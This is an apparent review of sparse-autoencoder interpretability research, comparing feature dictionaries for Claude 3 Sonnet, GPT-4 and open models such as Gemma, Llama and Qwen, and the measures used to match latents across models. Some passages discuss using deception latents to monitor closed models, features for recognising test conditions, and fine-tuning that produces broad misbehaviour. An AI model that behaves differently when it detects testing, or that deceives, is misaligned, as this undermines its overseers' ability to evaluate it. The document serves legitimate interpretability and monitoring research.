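# Recurrence of sparse-autoencoder features across proprietary and open language models

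## Sparse autoencoders, feature dictionaries and the question of recurrence

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can interpret. Each part is a learned unit, called a latent, that responds to some pattern in the text, such as a city, a programming error or a flattering tone. The full set of latents is the SAE's dictionary, and the largest dictionaries hold millions. Researchers now have dictionaries for many language models, and the question of recurrence is whether the same features appear in all of them.

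Recurrence matters for safety work because the most capable models are closed, so most outside research uses open ones. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI built dictionaries for their own models, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, but the weights of those models, the numbers that define the network, are not public. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, gave both safety and competition as reasons for withholding details such as Sonnet's size. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, released full SAEs for the much smaller GPT-2 but only a viewer for the GPT-4 dictionary. If a deception latent in an open model has a counterpart in a closed one, a monitoring method developed on the open model has some chance of working on the closed one. Otherwise, whoever holds the closed weights has to start again. Ognev, Vasson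 and colleagues (2026) note in *SharedSAE* that researchers typically do start again, training a new SAE and labelling its latents afresh for every model.

### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called its activation vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. At any depth, the vector is therefore a running sum of what the layers have contributed so far, called the residual stream. The SAEs for Sonnet and GPT-4 take their input from the residual stream at one chosen layer in each model.

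Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons. On this view, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, and a space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. Because nearly perpendicular directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks a little like several others, an effect called interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that whether a network uses superposition depends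 on how often its features are active. They trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, and so seldom active together, it stored more of them in overlapping directions.

An SAE tries to recover those overlapping directions. In the version that Gao and colleagues used, called TopK, it consists of two steps and a loss:

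z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the activation vector of one token, and b is a learned offset that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The encoder E is a matrix with one row per latent, and it computes a score for each latent. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, which gives z, the list of latent activations. The decoder D is a matrix with one column per latent. That column is the latent's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The reconstructed activation is x̂, and training adjusts E, D and b to minimize the squared error L over billions of tokens. Since the SAE can use only a few of its thousands or millions of latents on any one token, the error is lowest when each direction accounts for something common and distinct.

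Other designs enforce sparsity differently. Templeton and colleagues zeroed only the negative scores and added a penalty to the loss that grows with the total activation of the latents. Gao and colleagues objected that such a penalty also shrinks activations that should stay large. The open dictionaries in current use also vary. According to *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries apply a learned threshold to each latent, while those for Qwen and Llama use TopK. Two dictionaries can therefore differ because of how they were built, even without any difference between the models.

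### What one latent looks like

The loss has no term for meaning, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each latent responds to. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish a latent, which is the learned unit, from a feature, which is the property of the model's representations that the unit may capture, wholly or in part. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both.

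Templeton and colleagues collected the text snippets on which latent 31,164,353 in the largest Sonnet dictionary fired most strongly (its activating examples) and found that essentially all of them referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent also fired on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. It fired more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions.

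No one can read the examples for millions of latents, so language models usually write a short label describing each one and score how well the label fits. Scoring is the expensive part. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), labels for 540 latents cost about $5 to write and $45 to score. For the bridge latent, Claude 3 Opus graded roughly 1,000 activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations scored well, and weak ones scored lower.

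That drop is a reason for caution about labels. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical reading of the Sonnet work, argues that names taken from the top examples give a false sense of security, since the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when this latent fires. Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation covering every "stop" still scored well, because the scoring method mainly rewarded covering the true cases and did little to penalize covering too many. Two latents with the same label may therefore fire on rather different text, which limits what anyone can conclude from matching descriptions across models.

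Activating examples and labels both describe what activates a latent. To find out how the latent affects the output, researchers use steering. They force the latent to a chosen value while the model runs, which adds its decoder direction to the residual stream or subtracts it, and the later layers process the result. When researchers set the bridge latent to ten times its usual maximum, Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering can also suppress a latent's effect. When Templeton and colleagues set a latent for code errors far below zero, Sonnet predicted the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug. These tests are stronger evidence for an interpretation than more activating examples would be, because the interpretation came from text where the latent is active and researchers intervened where it was not.

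### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries tend to divide a subject more finely, a pattern called feature splitting. The smallest Sonnet dictionary, with about one million latents, had a single latent for San Francisco, while the four-million dictionary had two and the 34-million dictionary had eleven. Bricken and colleagues observed the same pattern with base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One latent in a dictionary of 512 became three in a dictionary of 4,096: one fired mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on strings that encode ordinary readable text. Latents can also merge from one size to the next, so the splits don't form a strict tree.

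Size also determines what a dictionary leaves out. Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They estimated that a dictionary would need roughly a billion working latents to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. A model may therefore represent a feature well even if the dictionary lacks it.

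Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's function, is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied an SAE for the open model Gemma 2 2B in which one latent seemed to detect words that start with S. It did not fire on "short". A separate latent for that word fired instead, and its decoder direction included a component of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" latent harmed the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. This happens because the training objective rewards sparsity. Since "short" always starts with S, one latent that combines the two features gives the same reconstruction as two separate latents, with fewer active. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial features and found it in all of the hundreds of language-model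 SAEs they tested.

They pointed out that latents meant to track bias or deception may have gaps of the same kind. The gaps also complicate comparisons between models, because two dictionaries can have them in different places. One model's "starts with S" latent may fire on "short" while the other's does not, even though both models can spell the word.

### Why the dictionaries do not line up

Latent 4,000 in one dictionary has no special relation to latent 4,000 in another, because the numbering is arbitrary. Shuffling the rows of E and the columns of D in the same way would not change what the SAE computes.

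Decoder directions from different models are also hard to compare. The models' activation vectors usually have different numbers of dimensions, and the angle between a 2,000-dimensional vector and a 4,000-dimensional one is undefined. Even if the dimensions match, the two models may use different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying a random invertible transformation to a representation, then undoing it in the weights that read from it, changes all the coordinates but leaves the model's behavior identical. In real models, the residual stream's coordinates are not entirely arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, also from Anthropic, provisionally attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm.

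Rotation can correct some of the difference in orientation between models. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) aligned the final layers of five models using only rotation, and retrieved matching items across models with an accuracy of 0.91 to 0.93. The same method did not work in the middle layers. This is a problem for comparing dictionaries, because Anthropic placed its Sonnet SAEs in the middle of the model, where it expected to find more abstract features.

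Models also differ in their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. One tokenizer may keep "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9", which leaves no obvious pair of activations to compare. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) widens the window of tokens in each model until both windows cover the same text, then takes the activation at the last token of each. The hope is that this activation captures the meaning of the whole window.

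Despite all these differences, latents can be compared by the texts on which they fire and by their effects on what the model predicts. Bricken and colleagues used both in their comparisons, and most later measures of similarity start from one or the other.

### Two strengths of the question

The idea that different networks learn similar features is older than SAEs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Zoom In* as the universality hypothesis, one of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. They had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine detail, in four different image-recognition networks. They called this evidence anecdotal and warned that different features can respond to many of the same pictures, as detectors of fur and of dog bodies do. They thought that if universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could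 draw up something like a periodic table of features. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

Bricken and colleagues tested the hypothesis in language models by training SAEs on two one-layer models that differed only in their random initialization. The median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other dictionary, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They described this as the most minimal version of universality one could hope for, since both models shared an architecture and a training set. Models could also share features but compute with them differently. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* found that Qwen models compare numbers with much the same internal circuit, while other families do the task in visibly different ways.

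Latent-level recurrence, the strict version, requires each latent in one dictionary to have a counterpart in the other. Splitting alone makes this unlikely to hold in general, since eleven San Francisco latents cannot match one-to-one with a single latent. Family-level recurrence is weaker. A feature family is the set of all latents in a dictionary that concern one broad concept, such as deception, and each family needs only some counterpart in the other dictionary, however that dictionary divides the concept. This weaker result is enough for a researcher who wants to know whether a closed model has anything like an open model's deception latents.

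But the weaker result is also easier to get for uninteresting reasons. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a model whose weights they had randomly shuffled, and it still produced many latents for single tokens such as "span" and "file". Some agreement between dictionaries may therefore come from the text used to train both SAEs. Bricken and colleagues could make little sense of the shuffled model's other latents, which suggests that richer features do depend on what a model has learned. Even then, Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of a deception latent, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Any large share of the web includes stories about liars, so a latent that fires on such stories could recur in every model trained on that much web text without playing any part in a model's own false statements.

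## The dictionaries built on Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and open models

Any test of recurrence starts from existing dictionaries. The ones for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are closed, but Google, Alibaba, the interpretability company Goodfire and others have released dictionaries for open models, which anyone can download and run. The dictionaries differ in size, training text and where in the model they are applied. Some of these differences can hide a match between two similar models, or make models that have little in common appear to match.

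### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. They used the chat model that customers were using rather than its base model. A base model has learned only to predict text, and a chat model (also called an instruct model) is a base model trained further to answer users.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes three SAEs, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, all trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP layers, so training an SAE on it takes less compute. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries therefore omit up to 35% of the variance and any features it carries.

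Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire over a sample of ten million tokens. By that test, about 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary has eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about four times as many latents that fired, roughly 12 million.

Anthropic kept the dictionaries private but published web pages for individual latents, including some for deception, sycophancy and code vulnerabilities. Each page shows passages from the 20 texts that activate the latent most strongly, with each token colored by activation strength, and links to a larger random sample. An interactive map places latents with similar decoder directions near each other. A visitor can see where a latent fired in Anthropic's text but cannot run it on new text. Anthropic also simplified the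 tokenizer for publication, so the token boundaries shown may differ from Sonnet's.

Templeton and colleagues hand-picked the latents they discuss at length, so these are a poor guide to the typical latent. As a check, they drew 100 latents and 100 neurons at random, had Claude 3 Opus explain each one, and then had it use the explanation to predict where the unit would activate in text it had not seen. The predictions were significantly better for the latents.

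### GPT-4

OpenAI published its GPT-4 work about two weeks later. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens. They chose a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, aiming for one that was rich in features but not yet specialized in predicting the next token. They used passages of 64 tokens, which they concede may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behavior to appear.

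Only 7% of these latents were dead. Gao and colleagues credit this to initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the working ones missed. As a result, the GPT-4 dictionary has more working latents than the largest Sonnet dictionary, about 15 million against 12 million, despite having about half as many in total. The team lacked the compute to train it until its error stopped falling.

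To measure what the dictionary loses, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions while the model ran. GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of its pretraining compute. On a more common measure, which compares this damage with the damage from deleting the activations, the dictionary scores 98.2%. Gao and colleagues distrust that measure because deleting the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good in comparison. Neither figure is comparable with the 65% for Sonnet, which measures how well the activations are reconstructed, not how good the predictions are. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the work, suggests that a full map of a frontier model might take billions or trillions of latents.

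The public viewer offers 65,536 of the dictionary's latents, about 0.4% of the total, according to a notice that the programmer Simon Willison copied out on the day of release (Willison, 2024). Because OpenAI did not publish its internal training data, the viewer shows the latents' activations on a version of The Pile, a public text collection, with several book and subtitle collections removed. OpenAI's example is a latent for phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Others respond to technical ideas such as algebraic rings, or to one concept in several languages. Some make no obvious sense, such as one Willison found that seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty.

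The safety-related latents that Gao and colleagues describe come from a GPT-2 dictionary with 131,072 latents. They wrote a prompt, traced which latents most affected the choice between two sets of possible next words, and soon found latents for profanity and for child sexual content. Forcing the profanity latent to negative values made GPT-2 swear much less. They report no similar search in GPT-4. Failing to find a deception latent in the GPT-4 viewer is weak evidence that the dictionary lacks one, since the viewer leaves out more than 99% of the latents.

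### The open suites

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models, as the first large open suite of dictionaries. Gemma Scope has dictionaries for three sites in each layer: the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP processes each token on its own.

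*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor suite, covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents at all three sites in every layer. At four depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model), the residual-stream dictionaries have up to a million latents. For one setting at those depths, the suite also includes repeat runs that differ only in their random starting point.

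For every base-model SAE in Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues made a chat-model counterpart by training it further on chat data. The user prompts came from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Gemma models generated the responses.

Llama Scope (2024) has dictionaries for every layer and sublayer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire released one dictionary each for the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, the same ones it used in its commercial tools. The 8B dictionary was trained on layer 19 and has 91 latents active per token on average, while the 70B dictionary was trained on layer 50 and has 121. Before release, Goodfire removed harmful and dead latents, which together made up about 30% of the 8B dictionary and 3.5% of the 70B one. Most of the harmful latents concerned graphic descriptions of crimes.

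*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes Alibaba's suite of dictionaries for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. The suite covers the residual stream at every layer of each model, and the dictionaries have 32,000 to 128,000 latents each. Almost none of the latents are dead. The widest dictionaries belong to two mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only part of the network. All the models except Qwen3.5-27B are base models.

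He and colleagues, also at Alibaba, trained a separate set of dictionaries on the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. Two Alibaba groups have therefore built dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B. One group trained on the base model with TopK and in-house text, and the other trained on the chat model with a learned threshold and educational web pages. Differences between the dictionaries could come from chat training, but also from the sparsity method or the training text.

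| Dictionary | Model | Site, layer and width | Sparsity method and training text | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | Chat | Residual stream, middle layer; 1M, 4M and 34M latents | Penalty on total activation; text only | Examples and names for selected latents; no weights |
| GPT-4 (2024) | GPT-4 | Residual stream, five-sixths through; 16M | TopK; 40 billion tokens of internal data | Examples for 65,536 latents; no weights |
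| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 | Three sites, all layers | Learned threshold | Weights, examples, machine-written labels |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, base and chat | Three sites, all layers; 16K and 256K, up to 1M at four depths | Learned threshold; text like Gemma 3's pretraining data, then chats for chat models | Weights, free to reuse with credit |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer and sublayer | TopK | Weights |
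| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B, chat | Layer 19 (8B), layer 50 (70B) | Adapted from an Anthropic recipe; LMSYS-Chat-1M | Weights under Meta's Llama licenses, minus removed latents; examples and labels for 70B |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, all base but one | Residual stream, all layers; 32K to 128K | TopK, 50 or 100 active; in-house pretraining data | Weights |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, chat | Three sites, all layers (8B: residual stream, layers 0–8); 16K and 65K for 1.7B | Learned threshold; educational web pages | Weights promised |

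People can browse the latents of many of the open dictionaries without running code by using Neuronpedia, a website that hosts examples and machine-written labels. Its page for latent 38,159 of Goodfire's 70B dictionary, for instance, has the label "safety and well-being", which a small Gemini model wrote. The site also hosts SAEs that individual researchers trained on newer open models, including Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

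### How design can create or hide a match

The dictionaries in the table differ most obviously in width. The largest Sonnet dictionary has more than 300 times as many working latents as the 32,000-latent dictionary for Qwen3-1.7B. Because of feature splitting and gaps in coverage, the two would differ even if the models were alike. Equal widths would not make the comparison fair either, because a million latents cover less of a large model than of a small one. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents held constant, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

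The dictionaries also differ in how many latents are active at once, from an average of about ten per token in the sparsest Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries to nearly 300 in Sonnet's. A dictionary limited to about ten omits a token's weaker features, so a latent may look more selective than its counterpart in a dictionary with more active latents, even if the two models represent the feature identically. In GPT-2, Gao and colleagues also found that latents were harder to explain as simple patterns of tokens when more could be active. Two dictionaries can therefore differ in how many of their latents get a clear label, which affects any comparison that relies on labels.

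Sonnet's dictionaries come from the middle of the model and GPT-4's from near the end. In GPT-2, earlier layers gave latents that were easier to explain by token patterns, while later layers were better at recovering properties that Gao and colleagues had chosen in advance, such as sentiment. A feature that appears in the Sonnet dictionary but not in GPT-4's could have faded by the later layer. Most of the open suites cover every layer, so researchers can compare features at similar depths. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, they can compare layer 18 with Sonnet and layer 30 with GPT-4.

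The open dictionary closest in design to Anthropic's smallest one is probably the million-latent Gemma Scope 2 dictionary for the residual stream of a Gemma 3 chat model, at 50% depth. The two dictionaries share the same site, relative depth and approximate width, and both are for chat models, but they differ in sparsity method and training text.

Training text can determine which features a dictionary contains. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* compared real chatbot conversations with web text as training data for an earlier SAE on the chat version of Llama 3 8B. Both gave interesting latents, but those from web text worked less well in chat. Goodfire guessed that this was because many influential features occur on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, which web pages lack. For that reason alone, a dictionary trained on web text could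 lack a persona or refusal latent. Web text can still produce such latents, though. In one study, He and colleagues trained only on educational web pages, then selected latents that fired often and strongly while a Qwen3 model refused to explain hacking. Steering with these latents pushed the models toward refusal.

A match between dictionaries can also be misleading if it comes from shared text. The Goodfire dictionaries and the chat versions of Gemma Scope 2 both draw on LMSYS-Chat-1M, and Goodfire attributes its latents for graphic crime to parts of that collection. If a similar family turned up in Gemma, researchers would first need to rule out that both SAEs had learned it from the same users' requests.

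The base and chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 have a related problem, which is that they share a starting point, so their resemblance is partly built in. McDougall and colleagues present this as an advantage because it makes the two versions directly comparable, and they cite earlier work at DeepMind in which SAEs moved from base to chat models without needing many of their latents reset. The shared starting point does help with tracking how a latent changes, but training both dictionaries from scratch would be a fairer test of whether a chat model and its base model have the same features.

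Some latents are missing from the published dictionaries because the publisher removed them. Goodfire removed a much larger share of the 8B dictionary than of the 70B one, though both figures include dead latents as well as harmful ones. A comparison of harmful-content families across the two Llama models could therefore find a gap caused by the removals rather than by the models. For its earlier Llama 3 preview, Goodfire offered safety researchers access to the removed latents on request.

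SAE suites differ in which activations they exclude, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which evaluated dozens of released SAEs. Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope leave out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Qwen-Scope drops activations with extremely large norms, without specifying the exact threshold, and its report says these occur most often on the first token of a sequence. In most layers of GPT-2, the first token's activation vector is more than ten times as long as the others, and the GPT-2 dictionaries that Gao and colleagues inspected always had a latent for first position among their three most active. Training an SAE without such vectors gives it no signal for learning that latent, even if the model produces the same large activations on the first token.

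Scaling also affects how much weight each token gets in training. Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation vector to the same length, which gives all tokens equal weight in the loss. Templeton and colleagues scaled all vectors by a single factor, so tokens with longer vectors kept more influence over what the SAE learned.

A latent's apparent meaning also depends on the text searched for examples after training. OpenAI's viewer searches The Pile, while Neuronpedia's page for the Goodfire latent uses 10,000 chat prompts of 128 tokens each. Two latents that respond to the same thing could be shown with encyclopedia articles in one viewer and requests for advice in the other, and a language model might label them differently. Researchers can remove this problem for open dictionaries by running both latents on the same text, but they cannot do so for Sonnet or GPT-4.

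### Disclosures since 2024

For newer models, Anthropic and OpenAI have reported selected features related to particular findings. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its report on the model's testing and safety, describes some features related to recognizing when the model is being tested but does not include the dictionary. OpenAI has used SAEs, including one for GPT-4o, to investigate why fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave more broadly.

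Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how that earlier investigation chose its latents. Its researchers compared a model before and after a problematic fine-tuning and kept the latents whose activations had changed most. This is a sensible way to look for a cause, but it gives a biased sample of a dictionary. A deception latent that was equally active before and after would be left out, so its absence from a published result is no evidence that the model lacks it. A reader also can't tell how many similar latents the researchers passed over.

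Outside access has also shrunk in some cases and grown in others. Goodfire had retired its demo and API by February 2026, although people who downloaded the Llama dictionaries can still run them. OpenAI's gpt-oss now gives outsiders access that they never had with GPT-4. Neuronpedia hosts dictionaries that the researcher Andy Arditi trained on the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss, and visitors can see examples and labels and run new text.

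## Measures of whether two latents are the same feature

Deciding whether two dictionaries share a feature requires a measure of how similar two latents are. Researchers compare the directions the latents add to the activations, the tokens on which they fire, their effects on the model's output, and their labels. These measures require different kinds of access to the models, and the same pair of latents can get the top score on one measure and zero on another.

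| Measure | What it compares | What it requires | Use between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder similarity | Directions in activation space | Both SAEs' weights and a common space | Only after fitting a map from one space to the other |
| Co-activation | Activations, token by token | Running both models and SAEs on the same text | Yes, once the tokens line up |
| Causal similarity | Changes in output when a latent is removed | Editing activations while the models run | Directly if the models share a vocabulary, otherwise by rating their text |
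| Label agreement | Written descriptions | A description or some examples of each latent | Yes, even for closed dictionaries |

Suvorikova and colleagues give formulas for decoder similarity, co-activation and causal similarity, assuming two SAEs trained at the same location in one model. They don't include label agreement, and only part of their framework applies to pairs of models.

### Decoder directions

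Take latent j in one SAE and latent k in another, with decoder directions dⱼ and dₖ scaled to length 1. Their decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

decoder(j, k) = dⱼ · dₖ

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It takes little compute because it needs only the SAEs' weights, not text. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used it to trace latents through the layers of Gemma 2 2B, where it worked well. A latent with a high cosine similarity to one in the MLP output tended to fire at the same time as that latent. Removing the most similar earlier latent also switched off the later one much more often than removing one picked at random from the five most similar.

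Cosine similarity can't compare latents whose vectors have different dimensions, which can happen even within one model. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs for Gemma 2 2B use 2,048-dimensional vectors and its residual-stream SAEs use 2,304-dimensional ones, so Laptev and colleagues had to train their own attention SAEs.

To compare latents from different models, researchers first fit a stitching map, a linear or affine map W from one model's activation space to the other's, and then compare Wdⱼ with dₖ. The map is necessary even for models with the same architecture and task. According to *Features of SAEs are universal*, a LessWrong post, the rotation between two such models looks like one drawn uniformly at random.

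Linear maps between models from different families are only approximate. Ognev and colleagues fitted such maps between four small base models (from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families) using 1.7 million tokens. On average, the maps explained 61% of the variance in the target model's activations. A low cosine similarity after mapping could therefore mean either that the two latents differ or that the map did not preserve the latent's direction.

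### Co-activation on shared text

Co-activation avoids the problem of coordinates. Write hⱼ for latent j's activation on a token, and take means over all the tokens in a text:

coactivation(j, k) = mean(hⱼhₖ) / √(mean(hⱼ²) · mean(hₖ²))

Suppose that over five tokens one latent has activations (4, 3, 0, 0, 0) and the other has (3, 4, 0, 0, 1). Their dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, and their Euclidean lengths are 5 and √26, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5√26), or about 0.94. The score is high because both latents fire strongly on the first two tokens, and the second latent's weak activation on the last token lowers the score only slightly.

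This version is uncentred, meaning it does not subtract each latent's average activation. The Pearson correlation does, and it gives 0.90 for the same numbers. The two measures differ less on long texts, because most latents are inactive on most tokens and their averages are close to zero. Ognev and colleagues use the Pearson correlation and keep the tokens on which only one latent fires, since dropping them would hide a real difference between the latents.

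Neither version depends on the overall scale of the activations, so doubling every activation of one latent leaves the score unchanged. This matters when comparing latents from different models, because the typical lengths of activation vectors in Ognev and colleagues' four models differ by three orders of magnitude.

A simpler check is to list the 50 tokens on which each latent fires most strongly and count how many appear on both lists. In a text of 100,000 tokens, two latents would share an average of about 0.025 tokens by chance. This count measures agreement at the strongest activations, which labels usually describe.

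The choice of text affects any measure of this kind. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs on a tiny model of children's stories and compared them on held-out stories. The same SAEs differed by 2.6% more on stories about families than on stories about animals, though this result did not hold consistently in larger models. The problem is worse for rare latents. If a deception latent never fires on the chosen text, its mean squared activation is zero and the score is undefined.

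#### Lining up the tokens

For models with different tokenizers, the window-widening method from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* aligned about 99% of 1,000 samples for each of two model pairs. Most failures were chat texts with emoji, unusual quotation marks or other special characters.

Ognev and colleagues extended the method to four models at once and aligned about 4 million positions. In 93% of cases, the window was a single token in every model. They capped windows at 16 tokens, and only 9 of about 11,500 text chunks failed to align completely. Seven of the failures came from Khmer, Hebrew or Lao text, which some tokenizers split in the middle of a character. The other two came from 17-digit strings in document identifiers, because Qwen3 and Gemma use one token per digit.

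Both versions skip special tokens, which is a more serious limitation for safety work. These tokens include the conversation markers that Goodfire suspected of carrying many influential features. A persona or refusal latent that fires mainly on those markers would be left out of the comparison, even if it matched well.

### Effects on the output

To measure causal similarity, researchers remove one latent's contribution and record how the output changes. If a is the activation vector at the SAE's location and F stands for the rest of the model, from that location to the scores for each possible next token, the effect of latent j is

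eⱼ = F(a − hⱼdⱼ) − F(a)

Causal similarity is then the same ratio as for co-activation, with effects in place of activations:

causal(j, k) = mean(eⱼ · eₖ) / √(mean(‖eⱼ‖²) · mean(‖eₖ‖²))

Suvorikova and colleagues proved that two of the three measures, decoder similarity and co-activation, can disagree completely, even when the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. In their first construction, activations always point in one direction but vary in strength, with one latent covering strengths up to 2 and another covering everything above. The two latents have identical decoder directions, so their decoder similarity is 1, but they never fire together, so their co-activation is 0. In the second construction, two perpendicular directions always appear together at equal strength, with one latent for each, so the decoder similarity is 0 and the co-activation is 1.

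These constructions show only that the two measures can disagree, and Laptev and colleagues' results suggest that they often agree inside a real model. But low reconstruction error doesn't rule out a disagreement, so researchers have to check both.

Causal similarity has a simple relation to the other two when the rest of the model is linear. In that case, a fixed matrix J turns a change in the activations into a change in the output, and

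causal(j, k) = coactivation(j, k) × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

The second factor is the cosine between the decoder directions after the later layers have transformed them. It can differ from plain decoder similarity because J need not preserve angles. For example, the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of about 0.98, but if the later layers ignore the first coordinate, only 0.1 and −0.1 remain, and the two latents push the output in opposite directions. Perpendicular directions can also have identical effects if J maps them to the same vector.

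Since a cosine is never larger than 1, causal similarity in the linear case cannot exceed co-activation. Two latents that never fire together therefore have zero causal similarity, even if they would have the same effect when active. The later layers of a language model aren't linear, so the formula is an approximation that works best for small changes. When J varies from token to token, the product no longer holds, but the linearized effects still have a similar upper limit, in which each token is weighted by how strongly the output responds to the two latents there.

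The same algebra works for two models that share a vocabulary, although Suvorikova and colleagues do not treat this case. Each model has its own matrix, J₁ or J₂, and the second factor becomes cos(J₁dⱼ, J₂dₖ). Both vectors are changes in scores for the same list of tokens, so comparing them requires no map between the two activation spaces. Co-activation can also be used unchanged once the tokens are aligned, but decoder similarity cannot.

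If the vocabularies differ, researchers can steer both models and compare the text they write. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* steered two models on 30 prompts at a range of strengths and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate each response for a chosen political slant and for coherence. Steering works whether or not the latent would have fired, so this comparison tests a direction's effect separately from where the latent normally fires. It is also coarser, because a 1-to-5 rating can miss differences it was not designed to capture.

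### Judging by labels

Labels are the only basis for comparison that needs no access to either model, but someone has to decide when two descriptions mean the same thing. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) used a language model to decide this. The paper matched latents between layers of GPT-2 and between layers of Gemma 2 2B, and scored the matches by label agreement.

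Cao and colleagues match latents without using labels. They represent each latent by the contexts on which it fires most strongly, each weighted by its activation. To compare latents from two layers, they take the hidden states of one layer at both sets of tokens, which places all the contexts in one space. They then compute the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set of contexts into the other. Two latents can be close without ever firing on the same token if the model represents their contexts similarly. This step does not require both layers to belong to the same model, although Cao and colleagues did not test it across models.

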